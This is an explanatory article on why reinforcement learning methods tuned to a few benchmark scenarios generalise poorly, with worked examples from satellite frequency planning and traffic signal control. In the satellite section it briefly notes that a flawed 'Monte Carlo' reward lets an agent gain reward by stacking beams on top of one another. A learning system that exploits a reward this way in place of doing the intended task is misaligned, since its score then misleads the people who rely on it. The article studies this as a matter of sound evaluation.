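# Why benchmark success on specific scenarios can reward hand-crafted reinforcement learning solutions that generalise poorly

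## How a reinforcement learning system is built, tuned and scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and collecting a numerical reward. Researchers have used it for board games, robots, traffic signals, power grids and drug design, among other things. They compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared tasks, mostly simulations, with a rule for scoring a program's behaviour. A benchmark in an applied field may consist of just a few fixed scenarios, such as one road junction with one day's traffic. The top-ranked method may be there because it learns better than the others, or because people adjusted everything around the learner to suit those few scenarios. In the second case, its advantage can vanish when the scenarios change.

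### The learning loop

In a reinforcement learning system that parks a car, the program that controls the car is the agent. Several times a second it receives an observation, such as the car's speed, the angle of its wheels and its distances to the kerb and the neighbouring cars. It then outputs an action, in this case a turn of the steering wheel and some pressure on a pedal. The car moves, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number that might be +100 for standing straight inside the bay, −50 for hitting another car and −1 for every second that passes. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

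A good turn of the wheel may pay off only ten seconds later, so the agent has to maximise a total over the whole attempt. The usual formula for a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, such as where the car starts. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, describes the whole subject as sequential decision-making under uncertainty, delayed consequences, constraints and limited information.

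An untrained driving agent often hits other cars, so training happens mostly in a simulator, where it is cheap and crashes are harmless. Anyone who can download the simulator can run the same scenario a million times, which considerably affects how far a benchmark score can be trusted.

### What people design around the learner

Learning fills in the weights of the network. People decide nearly everything else:

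- what goes into the observation, for instance raw camera images or a handful of distances that an engineer thinks relevant;
- the action space, which could be any steering angle at all or a list of five set manoeuvres;
- the reward function, including every bonus and penalty (without the −1 per second, an agent loses nothing by creeping into the bay over ten minutes);
- the shape of the network and the learning algorithm, with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights;
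- the simulator and the scenarios for training;
- fixed rules that override the agent, such as an automatic brake.

In satellite frequency planning, the designer has to choose six such elements. Each choice can determine whether the agent learns, and each can build knowledge about the scenario into the system. For example, five well-chosen manoeuvres make parking in one particular bay much easier to learn, but they may also make it impossible to park anywhere else.

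Because these choices matter so much, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, count every complete set of them as a separate algorithm. By that definition, even the simplest textbook method, which keeps its estimates in a lookup table instead of a neural network, counts as many algorithms. So does proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm for neural networks. Two research groups can both report results "with PPO" even though their systems share little beyond the update rule.

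The score used to rank agents is a further choice and may differ from the reward. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ranked simulated walking robots by the share of attempts in which the robot covered 20 metres. They avoided total reward partly because designers often reshape reward functions to help an agent learn and partly because different versions of the same simulated robot can have different reward functions hidden in their code.

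### The claim about application research

In *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, the MIT engineers Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) asked why so few published applications of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, had led to working systems. They reviewed work by researchers who develop general methods and test them on standard simulators, and work by specialists in fields such as satellite communications or health care who adapt a method to a problem of their own.

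They criticise general researchers for rarely taking their methods into the real world. They also criticise specialists in application communities, where success is "in many cases measured by the performance on specific scenarios". Designers who want to beat the best published result then fit their solutions to those scenarios, usually hand-crafting many elements of the system. The resulting solutions generalise poorly and disappoint the people who would have to run them, who would probably accept a lower score for a system that copes with more conditions.

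The argument depends on three claims, any of which could be false: that fields score methods on narrow scenarios, that narrow scoring leads designers to hand-craft more than they otherwise would, and that hand-crafted systems generalise worse than others. Garau-Luis and colleagues base these claims on their reading of the literature. They did not count how many application papers use narrow scenarios or compare hand-crafted systems with plainer ones, and their wording is suitably cautious ("tend to", "usually"). They know the literature well and their diagnosis is plausible, but it would take evidence from particular fields to show how often it holds.

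The problem space contains every scenario that a deployed system could face in the real world. For driving, this includes all roads, all traffic and all places. The known problem space contains the scenarios that designers know in advance, while the others come to light only after deployment. The operation space contains the conditions under which the system must work acceptably. A business usually sets the limits of this space by the quality of service it needs, so it may extend beyond the known problem space.

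In this picture, published demonstrations use scenarios that are both known and operationally relevant. The trained system will usually work somewhat beyond them, and may handle conditions that nobody needs. The obstacle to deployment is the part of the operation space where the system does not work well enough. A high score on three scenarios shows that the system works in those three, but gives little idea of how far beyond them it works.

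The size of the operation space O matters as much as the quality of the learner. OpenAI used PPO in simulation to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, and Garau-Luis and colleagues judge that the system almost certainly covered its operation space. Other groups used the same approach for driving and robot navigation, where the surroundings are more complex, and limited their real-world tests to tightly controlled conditions. The balloon company Google Loon replaced its existing controller with a learned one that keeps balloons near their stations. This problem was easier to learn because a balloon does not change the wind it flies in, which leaves the agent fewer interactions to learn.

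Garau-Luis and colleagues describe three options. Designers can build models that generalise better, which is what most general research attempts. They can build several specialised models that together cover the operation space, and leave the operator to decide when to use each. Or they can accept that no learned model will handle certain conditions and use another decision method for those.

In their view, using several specialised models is sometimes easier than designing one model for the whole operation space. This partly justifies narrow work, since a system for one type of junction is useful to a city that has many such junctions and knows which ones they are. But if every model needs its own round of hand-fitting, covering a complex operation space may take too much work. The operator also has to know where each model stops working, and a score from the middle of the model's range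 doesn't show this.

### Overfitted policies and overfitted methods

"Generalises poorly" can describe two faults. In policy overfitting, a trained policy does well on the scenarios it was trained on but badly on similar ones. In method overfitting, the training method's hand-crafted components and settings fit particular scenarios so closely that the method gives poor results on others, even after retraining on them.

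Retraining helps show whether a policy or the recipe that trained it generalises poorly. Suppose an agent parks perfectly in one simulated bay but badly in a bay half a metre narrower. A researcher then trains a new agent in the narrower bay with exactly the same recipe. If the new agent parks well, the recipe was sound and the first policy was overfitted. If it also fails, the recipe may be at fault, or the narrower bay may be harder. The researcher can then retune the recipe for that bay or try a quite different method there. If either succeeds, the old recipe was at fault. If nothing succeeds, the most likely explanation is that the bay is harder.

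In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), researchers tuned the settings of a PPO agent until it could park in a perpendicular bay. The same settings worked for diagonal parking but not for parallel parking, even with a reward function adjusted to the new manoeuvre. The agent reached a similar standard only after the researchers changed the learning rate, enlarged the store of past experience and the batches drawn from it, and trained for longer. This is a small example of method overfitting, and it happened even though nobody was trying to beat a rival. The failure may be partly because parallel parking is harder to learn, as the need for more data and longer training suggests.

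Packer and colleagues tested how well trained policies cope with changed conditions by varying physical quantities, such as a robot's mass or the strength of a push, in six standard simulated tasks. One version of each task kept the default values, a second drew new values from a range around the default before every attempt, and a third drew them from more extreme ranges. Agents trained on the default values usually succeeded considerably less often in the second version and less often still in the third. Training on varied values recovered much of the loss. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78% of attempts when trained and tested on the default version and in 71% when trained and tested on the second version. On a combined measure of conditions unlike those in training, it reached 48%. Results varied widely between tasks. For a one-legged hopping robot, the three figures were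 85.5%, 39.7% and 10.4%.

These falls were expected, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy from the default version would struggle in the second version and fail in the third. The experiment still shows that ordinary algorithms trained on varied conditions cope fairly well with similar variation and less well with conditions outside it.

An agent can also score higher in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. On Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which a car must get to the top of a hill, PPO scored 90% on the combined measure of unfamiliar conditions, compared with 84% when it trained and tested on the moderately varied version. Packer and colleagues attributed this to the extreme ranges, which contained many cars with a strong push that made the climb easy. A change of conditions alters the difficulty of the task as well as its familiarity, and a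 raw difference in scores mixes the two effects.

Policy overfitting may make training reward a poor basis for ranking algorithms. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared seven variants of PPO on five simulated control tasks. They measured each variant's reward in training and under four kinds of disturbance (noisy observations, noisy actions, a fluctuating environment and altered physics). In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training reward tended to be less robust. They conclude that ranking by training reward will often pick the least robust variant. But with only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only three of the 20 do. The safer conclusion is that training reward was a poor guide to robustness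 on these tasks.

### Mountain Car and the generalised domain

An extreme example of method overfitting involves no training. In Mountain Car, the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Researchers have studied this task for so long that they know the best policy. Whiteson and colleagues therefore imagine a "learning algorithm" that uses this policy from the first attempt and never changes it. No algorithm that actually learns can outscore it, because learning what works takes some attempts. The imagined algorithm would score very well on an ordinary benchmark, even though its designer supplied all its knowledge, it cannot learn, and it would fail on almost any other task.

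Real cases are milder and mostly innocent. Two years later, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, described how they arise. A designer tries one set of inputs, checks the result, tries another set, changes the learning rate and checks again. Each check teaches the designer more about the test. In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, limited data keeps the designer uncertain about what the test will contain. A public simulator supplies unlimited data, so the designer eventually has little uncertainty left.

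Whiteson and colleagues distinguish useful customisation from overfitting by a method's target, the whole range of problems it is meant for. Fitting a method to its target is good engineering, even if the method then does worse on other problems. Overfitting means fitting the method to the test in a way that makes it worse on the target. For example, a helicopter controller can reasonably include a hand-written rule about helicopters, but a rule about the wind on the day of the test would be overfitting.

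Their remedy is to put the uncertainty back. A generalised domain is a pair, G = ⟨Θ, P⟩, in which Θ is a set of problems and P is a probability distribution over them (this G has nothing to do with the set of scenarios above). Every problem θ in Θ specifies completely how the environment behaves and what it rewards. For each test run the evaluator draws a problem from P, and the score of an algorithm A is its average over the draws:

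score(A) = E[ s(A, θ) ], with θ drawn from P

where s(A, θ) is the result of A on problem θ. In effect the test scores a method over a weighted task family. Θ can be as narrow as one helicopter in different winds, or as broad as a whole mathematical class of decision problems.

Whiteson and colleagues, several of whom helped to organise the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, designed generalised domains for it. The evaluation covered six domains, and *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) explains that the organisers redesigned it to encourage robust learning methods in a way that earlier competitions had not. One task in these competitions was to hover a helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point. The wind changed from trial to trial and the agent did not know it in advance, so the agent had to adapt in flight.

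The stored policy is useless on this kind of test because no single fixed policy does well across a varied Θ, except in degenerate cases. Designers may tune as much as they like, but they cannot know which problem comes next, so the comparison between methods stays fair.

Testing on a family of problems has limits, which Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge. A learner that suits a whole family of Mountain Cars may still fail on everything else, so method overfitting continues outside Θ. Someone also has to choose Θ and P. If the organisers misjudge the winds that real helicopters meet, designers will fit their methods to the wrong winds. The later paper calls this "uncertainty overfitting" and proposes keeping the distribution secret. Designers receive a few sample problems for tuning, and the evaluator tests on others that are truly held out. This works for a competition with a trusted referee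 but badly for comparing methods published years apart, since the distribution would have to stay secret the whole time. Averaging is also difficult because scores on different problems may not be on comparable scales.

### The best of a hundred configurations

Method overfitting needs no deliberate hand-crafting. Picking a winner is enough, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a team tries 100 configurations (complete sets of design choices) and scores each on one scenario. Each configuration's score, measured relative to the average of all configurations, is S = Q + F. Q is the configuration's general quality, which is the same in every scenario, and F is its fit to this particular scenario. Q and F are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 3 and 4. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 9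 + 16 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the winning configuration therefore scores about 2.5 × 5 = 12.5 points above the average.

On average, 9/25 (36%) of that lead, or about 4.5 points, is general quality. Q is the sum of (9/25)S and a remainder R = Q − (9/25)S. The covariance of R with S is 9 − (9/25) × 25 = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. The team picks its winner by S alone, so R still averages zero for the winner, which leaves (9/25)S as its expected quality. The other 8 points are fit. On a fresh scenario the configuration gets a new, independent value of F that averages zero, so those 8 points disappear on average.

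| Configurations tried | Winner's average lead on the benchmark | Average lead on a fresh scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 |

More searching still improves the score on the fresh scenario, but it improves the benchmark score far more, so the gap between the two widens from about 5 points to more than 10.

Run-to-run noise lowers the share further. Training starts from random weights and the agent tries random actions, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices. If noise with a standard deviation of τ enters each score, the share that carries over to a new scenario becomes 9/(25 + τ²), or 18% when τ = 5. The winner then seems to lead by 17.7 points, of which 8.9 remain in a second run on the same scenario and 3.2 remain on a new one. Averaging five runs for every configuration divides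 the noise variance by five and raises the share to 30%.

The same program can score very differently with different random seeds. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of standard reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that scored best on a given task. On a task in which a simulated robot arm picks up an object and places it, one of the resulting programs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three seeds. The average, 964.7, is 141 times that of the starting program, but almost all of it comes from one run.

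Unequal tuning gives one method a lead over another that is equally good. If the first gets 100 tries and the second, the baseline, gets a single try with default settings, the first will win by 12.5 points on average. Some of that lead persists on a fresh scenario, so only equal tuning, and not a held-out test, exposes the weak baseline.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied tuning across ten algorithms and 114 sets of recorded data. Their agents learned only from the recordings, so the figures may differ for agents that learn by trial and error. Thorough tuning raised the scores of established methods well above those from published settings and changed their ranking. In 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, changing the settings affected the score more than changing the random seed did. Among the best quarter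 of settings, the two effects were about equal, so rankings are most exposed to luck near the top.

Omi and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of how much tuning carries over in practice. They pooled the settings that had done well in some environments and applied them, unchanged, to environments they had left out. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the source of the recordings, the default settings of a standard software library scored 0.47, the pooled settings 0.70 and full tuning on each target environment 0.93. About half of the gain from tuning therefore carried over, compared with 36% in the invented example. That half is too high an estimate for a real benchmark winner tuned on one scenario, because pooling over many environments filters out much of the environment-specific fit that such a winner would keep.

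The programs of Li and colleagues are closer to that situation, because each was found by searching on a single task. The researchers ran four winning programs on eight other simulated locomotion tasks. Three of the four improved results on six or seven of the eight. The fourth improved only two and made the average worse. It contained thresholds at fixed numbers of training steps, whereas a program that carried over well tied its schedules to the fraction of training completed. A program optimised for one task can evidently still work on others, and when it fails the cause can be as specific as a hard-coded number. However, all the tasks were of one broad kind, and some of the improvement may have come from fixing a weak baseline. For one family of algorithms, the median gain was 39.8% over the researchers' own plain version, on 17 tasks, but 2.6% over stronger public versions, on nine.

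The calculation also assumes that quality and fit are independent. If the choices that suit the test scenario do harm elsewhere, the two are negatively correlated and the share falls. In the example, the share reaches zero at a correlation of −0.75. If the correlation is more negative than that, the benchmark winner is on average worse than a configuration picked at random. The opposed rankings that Zhao and colleagues found would fit this pattern if they hold up with more variants.

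Scoring on more scenarios has the opposite effect. If the team averages each configuration over ten independent scenarios, the variance of F drops from 16 to 1.6 and the share of the lead that carries over rises to 9/10.6, or 85%. The best of 100 configurations then has a smaller lead on the benchmark, 8.2 points, but 6.9 of those points carry over, up from 4.5. In practice, rankings can still depend on which datasets are chosen. When Omi and colleagues drew random selections of ten from their 57 datasets on continuous control, the overall winner failed to come first in 24.7% of the selections, and with twenty datasets it still failed in 15.5%. By searching through such selections, they found three benchmarks, of ten or twelve datasets each, with three different winners.

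## Satellite frequency planning: six design choices and no overall winner

Garau-Luis and colleagues had studied an application of their own before they criticised application communities for judging methods on specific scenarios. In *Applicability and Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Satellite Frequency Plan Design*, Garau Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2020) trained agents to divide radio spectrum among satellite beams. They varied both the agent's design and the scenario, which shows whether the best design depends on the scenario.

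### Fitting beams into a grid

A modern communications satellite serves its users through many narrow radio beams, each covering a patch of ground. Every beam needs a stretch of the radio spectrum, and nearby beams on the same frequencies can interfere with each other. In this study, each beam's position and required bandwidth are inputs, and the agent decides only where in the spectrum to place each beam.

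The options form a grid whose columns are equal slices of spectrum, called slots. The grid has several rows, called "frequency groups", because a satellite can use the same spectrum several times, each time in two polarisations (the radio wave rotates left or right). A beam that needs three slots fills three neighbouring cells in one row, so the agent only has to pick the row and the first slot.

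Two kinds of constraint apply. Satellites in many orbits move relative to the ground and hand beams over to one another, so beams that share a satellite at any point must not overlap in the same row. Beams that point at neighbouring places must not overlap in any row with the same polarisation. If one occupies slots 6 to 8 in row 5, its neighbour cannot use those slots in any odd-numbered row.

Even a small case, with 100 beams, 4 rows and 20 slots, allows 80¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10¹⁹⁰. The agent therefore places one beam at a time, and its score is the number of beams that break no constraint. Garau Luis and colleagues drew the beams at random from a set of 5,000 based on real data and used separate beams for training and testing. Random placement scores 83.5 out of 100 on average.

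### Six elements and 72 agents

They tried two or three alternatives for each of six elements:

- State representation, meaning what the agent observes. It always includes a map of the cells that conflict with beams already in place. An optional "lookahead" layer adds information about the beams still to come, such as how many remain.
- Action space. In the "grid" version, the agent picks any cell directly. In the "Tetris-like" version, a beam appears in a random cell and the agent moves it up, down, left or right until it chooses "new", which fixes the beam and brings in the next one.
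- Reward function. The agent receives the change in the number of valid beams after each placement, or the total number at the very end, or a "Monte Carlo" reward, for which the simulator places the remaining beams at random and counts how many more valid beams result.
- Policy network. Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the grid, feed either ordinary fully connected layers or an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps.
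- Optimiser. The choice is between PPO and the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the value of every available action and learns repeatedly from stored experience.
- Training environment. The agent trains with 100 beams, as in the test, or with 200, to make training harder than the test.

The first experiment used DQN and fully connected layers throughout. It tested 72 agents, covering every combination of the other four design choices and three discount factors (γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). The best agent placed 99.8 out of 100 beams correctly. It used the grid action space, the lookahead layer, a reward after each beam, γ = 0.1 and 100 training beams.

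Only 19 of the 72 agents beat random placement. The reward function explains most of the failures, since all 48 agents with the end-of-plan or Monte Carlo reward did worse than random. Garau Luis and colleagues conclude that delaying the reward brings no apparent advantage here, but their values of the discount factor γ shrank the end-of-plan reward too much for a fair test. With γ = 0.9, a final reward of 100 counts for only 100 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.003, when the agent places the first beam. With γ = 0.99 it would count for about 37, so the end-of-plan reward may have looked useless only because of the discount factor.

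The Monte Carlo reward has a different problem. Its formula subtracts the beams that are already valid, so it rewards the agent for leaving room rather than for placing the current beam well. An agent could get more reward by placing beams on top of one another. That may be why grid agents with this reward and γ = 0.9 placed only two or three of 100 beams correctly.

### More beams and higher demand

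For 500 beams, Garau Luis and colleagues enlarged the grid to 16 rows and 80 slots and trained new agents, keeping the reward function and γ that had worked best for 100 beams. In a separate test, they took agents trained on normal demand and, without retraining them, tested them on beams that needed two or four times as much bandwidth on average. The table shows the percentage of beams placed correctly by DQN agents and by random placement.

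| Beams | Demand in the test | Action space | With lookahead | Without lookahead | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | as in training | grid | 99.8 | 95.6 | 83.5 |
| 100 | as in training | Tetris-like | 92.0 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | as in training | grid | 64.0 | 65.6 | 86.0 |
| 500 | as in training | Tetris-like | 92.3 | 95.8 | 86.0 |
| 100 | doubled | grid | 84.9 | 84.4 | 81.3 |
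| 100 | quadrupled | grid | 52.6 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| 500 | doubled | Tetris-like | 90.6 | 86.8 | 80.0 |
| 500 | quadrupled | Tetris-like | 49.8 | 67.4 | 45.4 |

With 500 beams, the design that nearly solved the 100-beam scenario did much worse than random placement. Random placement itself did slightly better than it had with 100 beams, so the larger scenario was not inherently harder. The problem was the number of actions, which rose from 80 to 1,280 because the grid version has one action per cell, while the Tetris-like version always has five. Training was four times as long (200,000 steps instead of 50,000), but the average number of tries per cell still fell from 625 to 156.

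This is method overfitting, because the grid design failed even after retraining on the larger scenario, where another design succeeded. Longer training or more exploration might have made it work, but the study tested neither.

The lookahead layer improves some results in the table and worsens others. With 100 beams, it raises the grid version's result by 4.2 percentage points and lowers the Tetris-like version's by 3.8. Garau Luis and colleagues explain that an agent that can put a beam anywhere benefits from information about what is still to come, whereas an agent that has to start from a random cell can make less use of it. With 500 beams, the layer worsens the Tetris-like version's result at normal demand, improves it when demand doubles and lowers it by 17.6 points when demand quadruples. The last result may occur because the layer then contains values far outside the range the network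 was trained on.

The layer's effect also depends on the learning algorithm. For 100 beams on the grid, it helped DQN but lowered the score of PPO with fully connected layers from 97.5% to 94.9%.

An agent's score can fall in the demand test because its policy overfits or because the task is harder, and comparing it with random placement helps to separate the two. With 100 beams, quadrupling demand lowered random placement's score by 11.6 points and the best agent's by 47.2, so difficulty explains only a small part of the agent's drop. With 500 beams, random placement lost 40.6 points and the better agent only 28.4, mainly because the beams no longer fitted easily into the available spectrum.

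Small differences in the table are not very reliable because the averages cover only eight parallel environments and the study reports no repeated training runs with other random seeds. The score of 99.8 was also selected as the best of 72 test scores. But the reversal between 100 and 500 beams is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

### What a study of one scenario would have recommended

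A team that tested only 100 beams would have recommended the grid with the lookahead layer and reported an almost perfect score, while a team that tested only 500 would have recommended the Tetris-like version without that layer. Both could have tuned carefully and reported honestly. Garau Luis and colleagues note that several earlier satellite studies tested their agents with fewer than 50 beams. With so few, the grid version has few actions to learn and would probably look like the natural choice, although future constellations will have thousands of beams.

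The choice of optimiser depends on the scenario in the same way. With 1,000 beams and the Tetris-like action space, DQN placed 96.2% correctly and the better PPO agent 95.7%, so a team that tested only this scenario could have picked either. With 2,000 beams on a grid of the same size, DQN fell to 87.3%, PPO with fully connected layers to 57.0%, which is no better than random placement, and PPO with the LSTM to 48.4%. More training might have narrowed the gap.

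DQN with fully connected layers was part of the best combination at every constellation size, so not every choice has to change with the scenario. But the experiments on large constellations, with 1,000 and 2,000 beams, tried only one action space and one state representation, and no experiment combined DQN with the LSTM. Garau Luis and colleagues recommend tuning the representation, like other settings, to the operating conditions.

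### The case for fast decisions

Despite these results, Garau Luis and colleagues consider reinforcement learning an adequate method for the task, mainly because it decides quickly. Demand changes constantly, and a trained agent can produce a new plan just by running its network. Search methods such as genetic algorithms, which repeatedly modify and compare candidate plans, have to start a new search. The agent can also start from an existing plan and move only a few beams. A second program could repair the beams that break constraints, up to about 15% of the total. In a review of the field, *Towards Autonomous Satellite Communications*, Garau-Luis, Eiskowitz and colleagues (2021) likewise judge that search methods suit smaller numbers of beams and that learning is competitive when there are many beams and little time.

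The 2020 experiments do not establish how large this advantage is. They include no timings, and their only baseline is random placement, although a stronger one existed. In *Frequency Plan Design for Multibeam Satellite Constellations Using Linear Programming*, Garau-Luis, Aliaga and colleagues (2022) describe a greedy rule, developed partly by the same MIT group, that places beams one by one and quickly produces valid plans. They point out that the learned method does not always satisfy every constraint. They object that the greedy rule cannot pursue a goal such as more bandwidth, but in the 2020 task the bandwidth was fixed and only validity counted. The greedy rule would therefore have been the obvious baseline, especially as the best agents had learned to act greedily.

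The 2022 method uses integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for the best plan that satisfies exact constraints. For 1,060 beams, it raised the share of capacity in use from 14% to more than 60%. It took 10 to 46 minutes to converge, depending on how many beams it adjusted at once, though the fastest version doubled the bandwidth in just over two minutes. These times are short enough for a plan that lasts several hours, but not for one that has to change within seconds.

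Planning ahead can reduce the need for speed. *Dynamic Frequency Assignment for Mobile Users in Multibeam Satellite Constellations* (Casadesus-Vila, Garau-Luis and colleagues, 2024) also uses linear programming, but for users on ships and aircraft. Its method leaves some margin for events such as delayed flights, then adjusts the plan during operation. It served more than 99.97% of users in simulations with over 900 beams.

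Learned planners can be much faster than solvers. *LEO Satellite Network Orchestration with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a graph neural network that assigns ground areas to satellites and ground stations more than 100 times faster than direct optimisation. The neural network is trained on many snapshots of the moving constellation, without reinforcement learning, so the result supports fast trained networks more than reinforcement learning in particular.

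### Satellite studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still relies on a single set-up. *Interference-Graph-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Beam Hopping LEO Satellite Networks* (Yuan, Yang and Zhang, 2026) trains a team of agents to switch 8 beams among 32 areas on the ground. The system includes a hand-crafted graph of which beams disturb each other, built from three measures with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It carried 34.4% more data than QMIX, a standard method for teams of agents. Yuan, Yang and Zhang varied only the number of beams active at once and the cut-off for links in the graph, and only for their own method. These results can't show whether the graph helps in larger systems, though it may well do so.

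Other researchers have varied their test conditions more. *Multi-Satellite Beam Hopping and Power Allocation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an agent with four other methods at several traffic levels and finds that its advantage grows with demand, up to 8.9% more data at the heaviest level. *Model-Free Robust Beamforming in Satellite Downlink Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both a single satellite and several cooperating satellites, and tests each setup with two models of measurement error. Its learned methods match or beat two analytical baselines.

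*When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) simulated three traffic patterns that had not been used to design the reward weights. In two of them, raising the penalty for switching by 20% brought large gains, while the third responded most to changes in the weight on total data rate. This small simulation suggests that reward weights, too, can suit one scenario and not another.

The broadest test of a trained policy is in *iSatCR* (2026), where agents decide which satellite should process an image and how to route it to the ground. The agents trained on a simulated constellation of 288 satellites and then ran on models of four others, from Iridium with 66 satellites to part of Starlink with 720. *iSatCR* had the shortest delays and lost the least data in all four. It has several hand-crafted components, including a rule that stops an agent from processing the same data twice. That rule applies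 in any constellation, and each agent observes only satellites up to three links away, so neither component ties the policy to a particular network size.

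## Traffic signals: rankings from one intersection tested on 164

In satellite planning, changing the number of beams was enough to reverse a ranking. Road intersections differ in many more ways, including lanes, speed limits and traffic, and a large city has hundreds with signals. But researchers have often compared learned signal controllers at only a few intersections. When a group at MIT trained four such controllers from scratch at each of 164 intersections, all four did worse than two conventional controllers that don't learn.

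### What a signal controller decides

Traffic engineers divide the traffic through an intersection into phases, such as northbound cars going straight. Two phases conflict if their paths cross. Every few seconds, a learning agent observes the approaching traffic and gives a green light to a combination of phases that do not conflict. The usual aim is to minimise delay, the extra time vehicles take because of the signals.

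Designers make very different choices about what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon (2021) found that some agents observe the number, speed and waiting time of all approaching vehicles, while others observe only the queue in each lane or the waiting time of the first car. The assumed sensors reach 50 metres in one study, 200 metres in another and the full length of the road in a third. The reward may penalise queues, delay, waiting time or "pressure", a measure of how unevenly cars queue before and after the intersection.

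The choice of reward can have a large effect. In tests with the simulator *LightSim* (2026), rewarding lower pressure led to shorter queues than rewarding shorter queues directly (a queue score of −16,762 compared with −25,099). Rewarding throughput produced the longest queues, with a score of −41,435.

Many studies also simplify the rules for changing phases. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* that controllers in the field enforce minimum green times and restrict which phases may run together, but many learned controllers use a reduced set of phases or a fixed sequence.

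Researchers also choose the roads. According to Ault and Sharon, many earlier studies used custom scenarios "tailored for the evaluated RL algorithm". One group took an established model of Monaco, added 18 artificial signals and raised the traffic to levels nobody had validated.

### Six tasks in Cologne and Ingolstadt

Ault and Sharon built a benchmark called RESCO (Reinforced Signal Control) so that researchers could compare methods on the same roads. It uses SUMO, a simulator that transport engineers widely accept, and models of two German cities with calibrated traffic. Each city has three tasks: a single intersection, a corridor of several intersections and a congested district. The agent acts every ten seconds, and if it changes the phase, the light is yellow for the first three.

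The benchmark includes these learned controllers:

- IDQN trains a separate DQN agent for each intersection.
- IPPO uses almost the same network but trains it with PPO.
- MPLight shares one DQN agent among all intersections, with pressure as both observation and reward. An extended version, MPLight*, also receives IDQN's inputs.
- FMA2C gives each intersection its own agent and adds managing agents that set goals for whole regions.

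RESCO also includes controllers that do not learn. A fixed-time plan repeats the same cycle of green lights whatever the traffic. Max pressure reacts to traffic with a simple rule. For each movement, it takes the queue of waiting cars and subtracts the queue on the road they will enter, then gives green to the combination of phases with the highest total.

Suppose eight cars are waiting to go north, onto a road where seven are already queuing, and five are waiting to go east, onto a clear road. The pressures are 8 − 7 = 1 and 5 − 0 = 5, so the eastbound cars go first although their queue is shorter. This keeps cars from entering a road that is already full.

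Ault and Sharon ran every learned controller with the same settings on all six tasks. The table shows the average delay per vehicle in seconds, using the better version of MPLight.

| Task | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one intersection | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt, district | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
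| Cologne, one intersection | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, district | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

IPPO has the lowest delay in four tasks, but at the single Cologne intersection its delay is about twice that of any other method. These figures come from each method's best training episode, averaged over five random seeds, which favours unstable methods. In the Ingolstadt district, for example, MPLight's delay fell to 78 seconds in episode 64 but later rose to more than 200. When methods are scored on the last ten training episodes instead, IDQN beats the other learned methods in five of the six tasks.

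The rankings also depended on the roads. FMA2C's original test, on an artificial grid of 16 intersections, had a reported improvement of 19% over IDQN. Ault and Sharon measured an improvement of 44% on a similar grid, but IDQN did better than FMA2C on all six German tasks. The two tests also made different assumptions about sensors, which may explain part of the reversal.

### 164 intersections in Salt Lake City

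*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested six controllers from RESCO (IDQN, IPPO, both versions of MPLight, max pressure and a tuned fixed-time plan) on a task family from Salt Lake City. It described each intersection by its number of lanes, lane length, speed limit, traffic volume, left-turn lanes and right-turn lanes, using public maps and records from Utah's transport department. The appendix mentions 345 intersections, so the 164 tested are presumably the distinct types among them. The paper weights each type by how often it occurs in the city.

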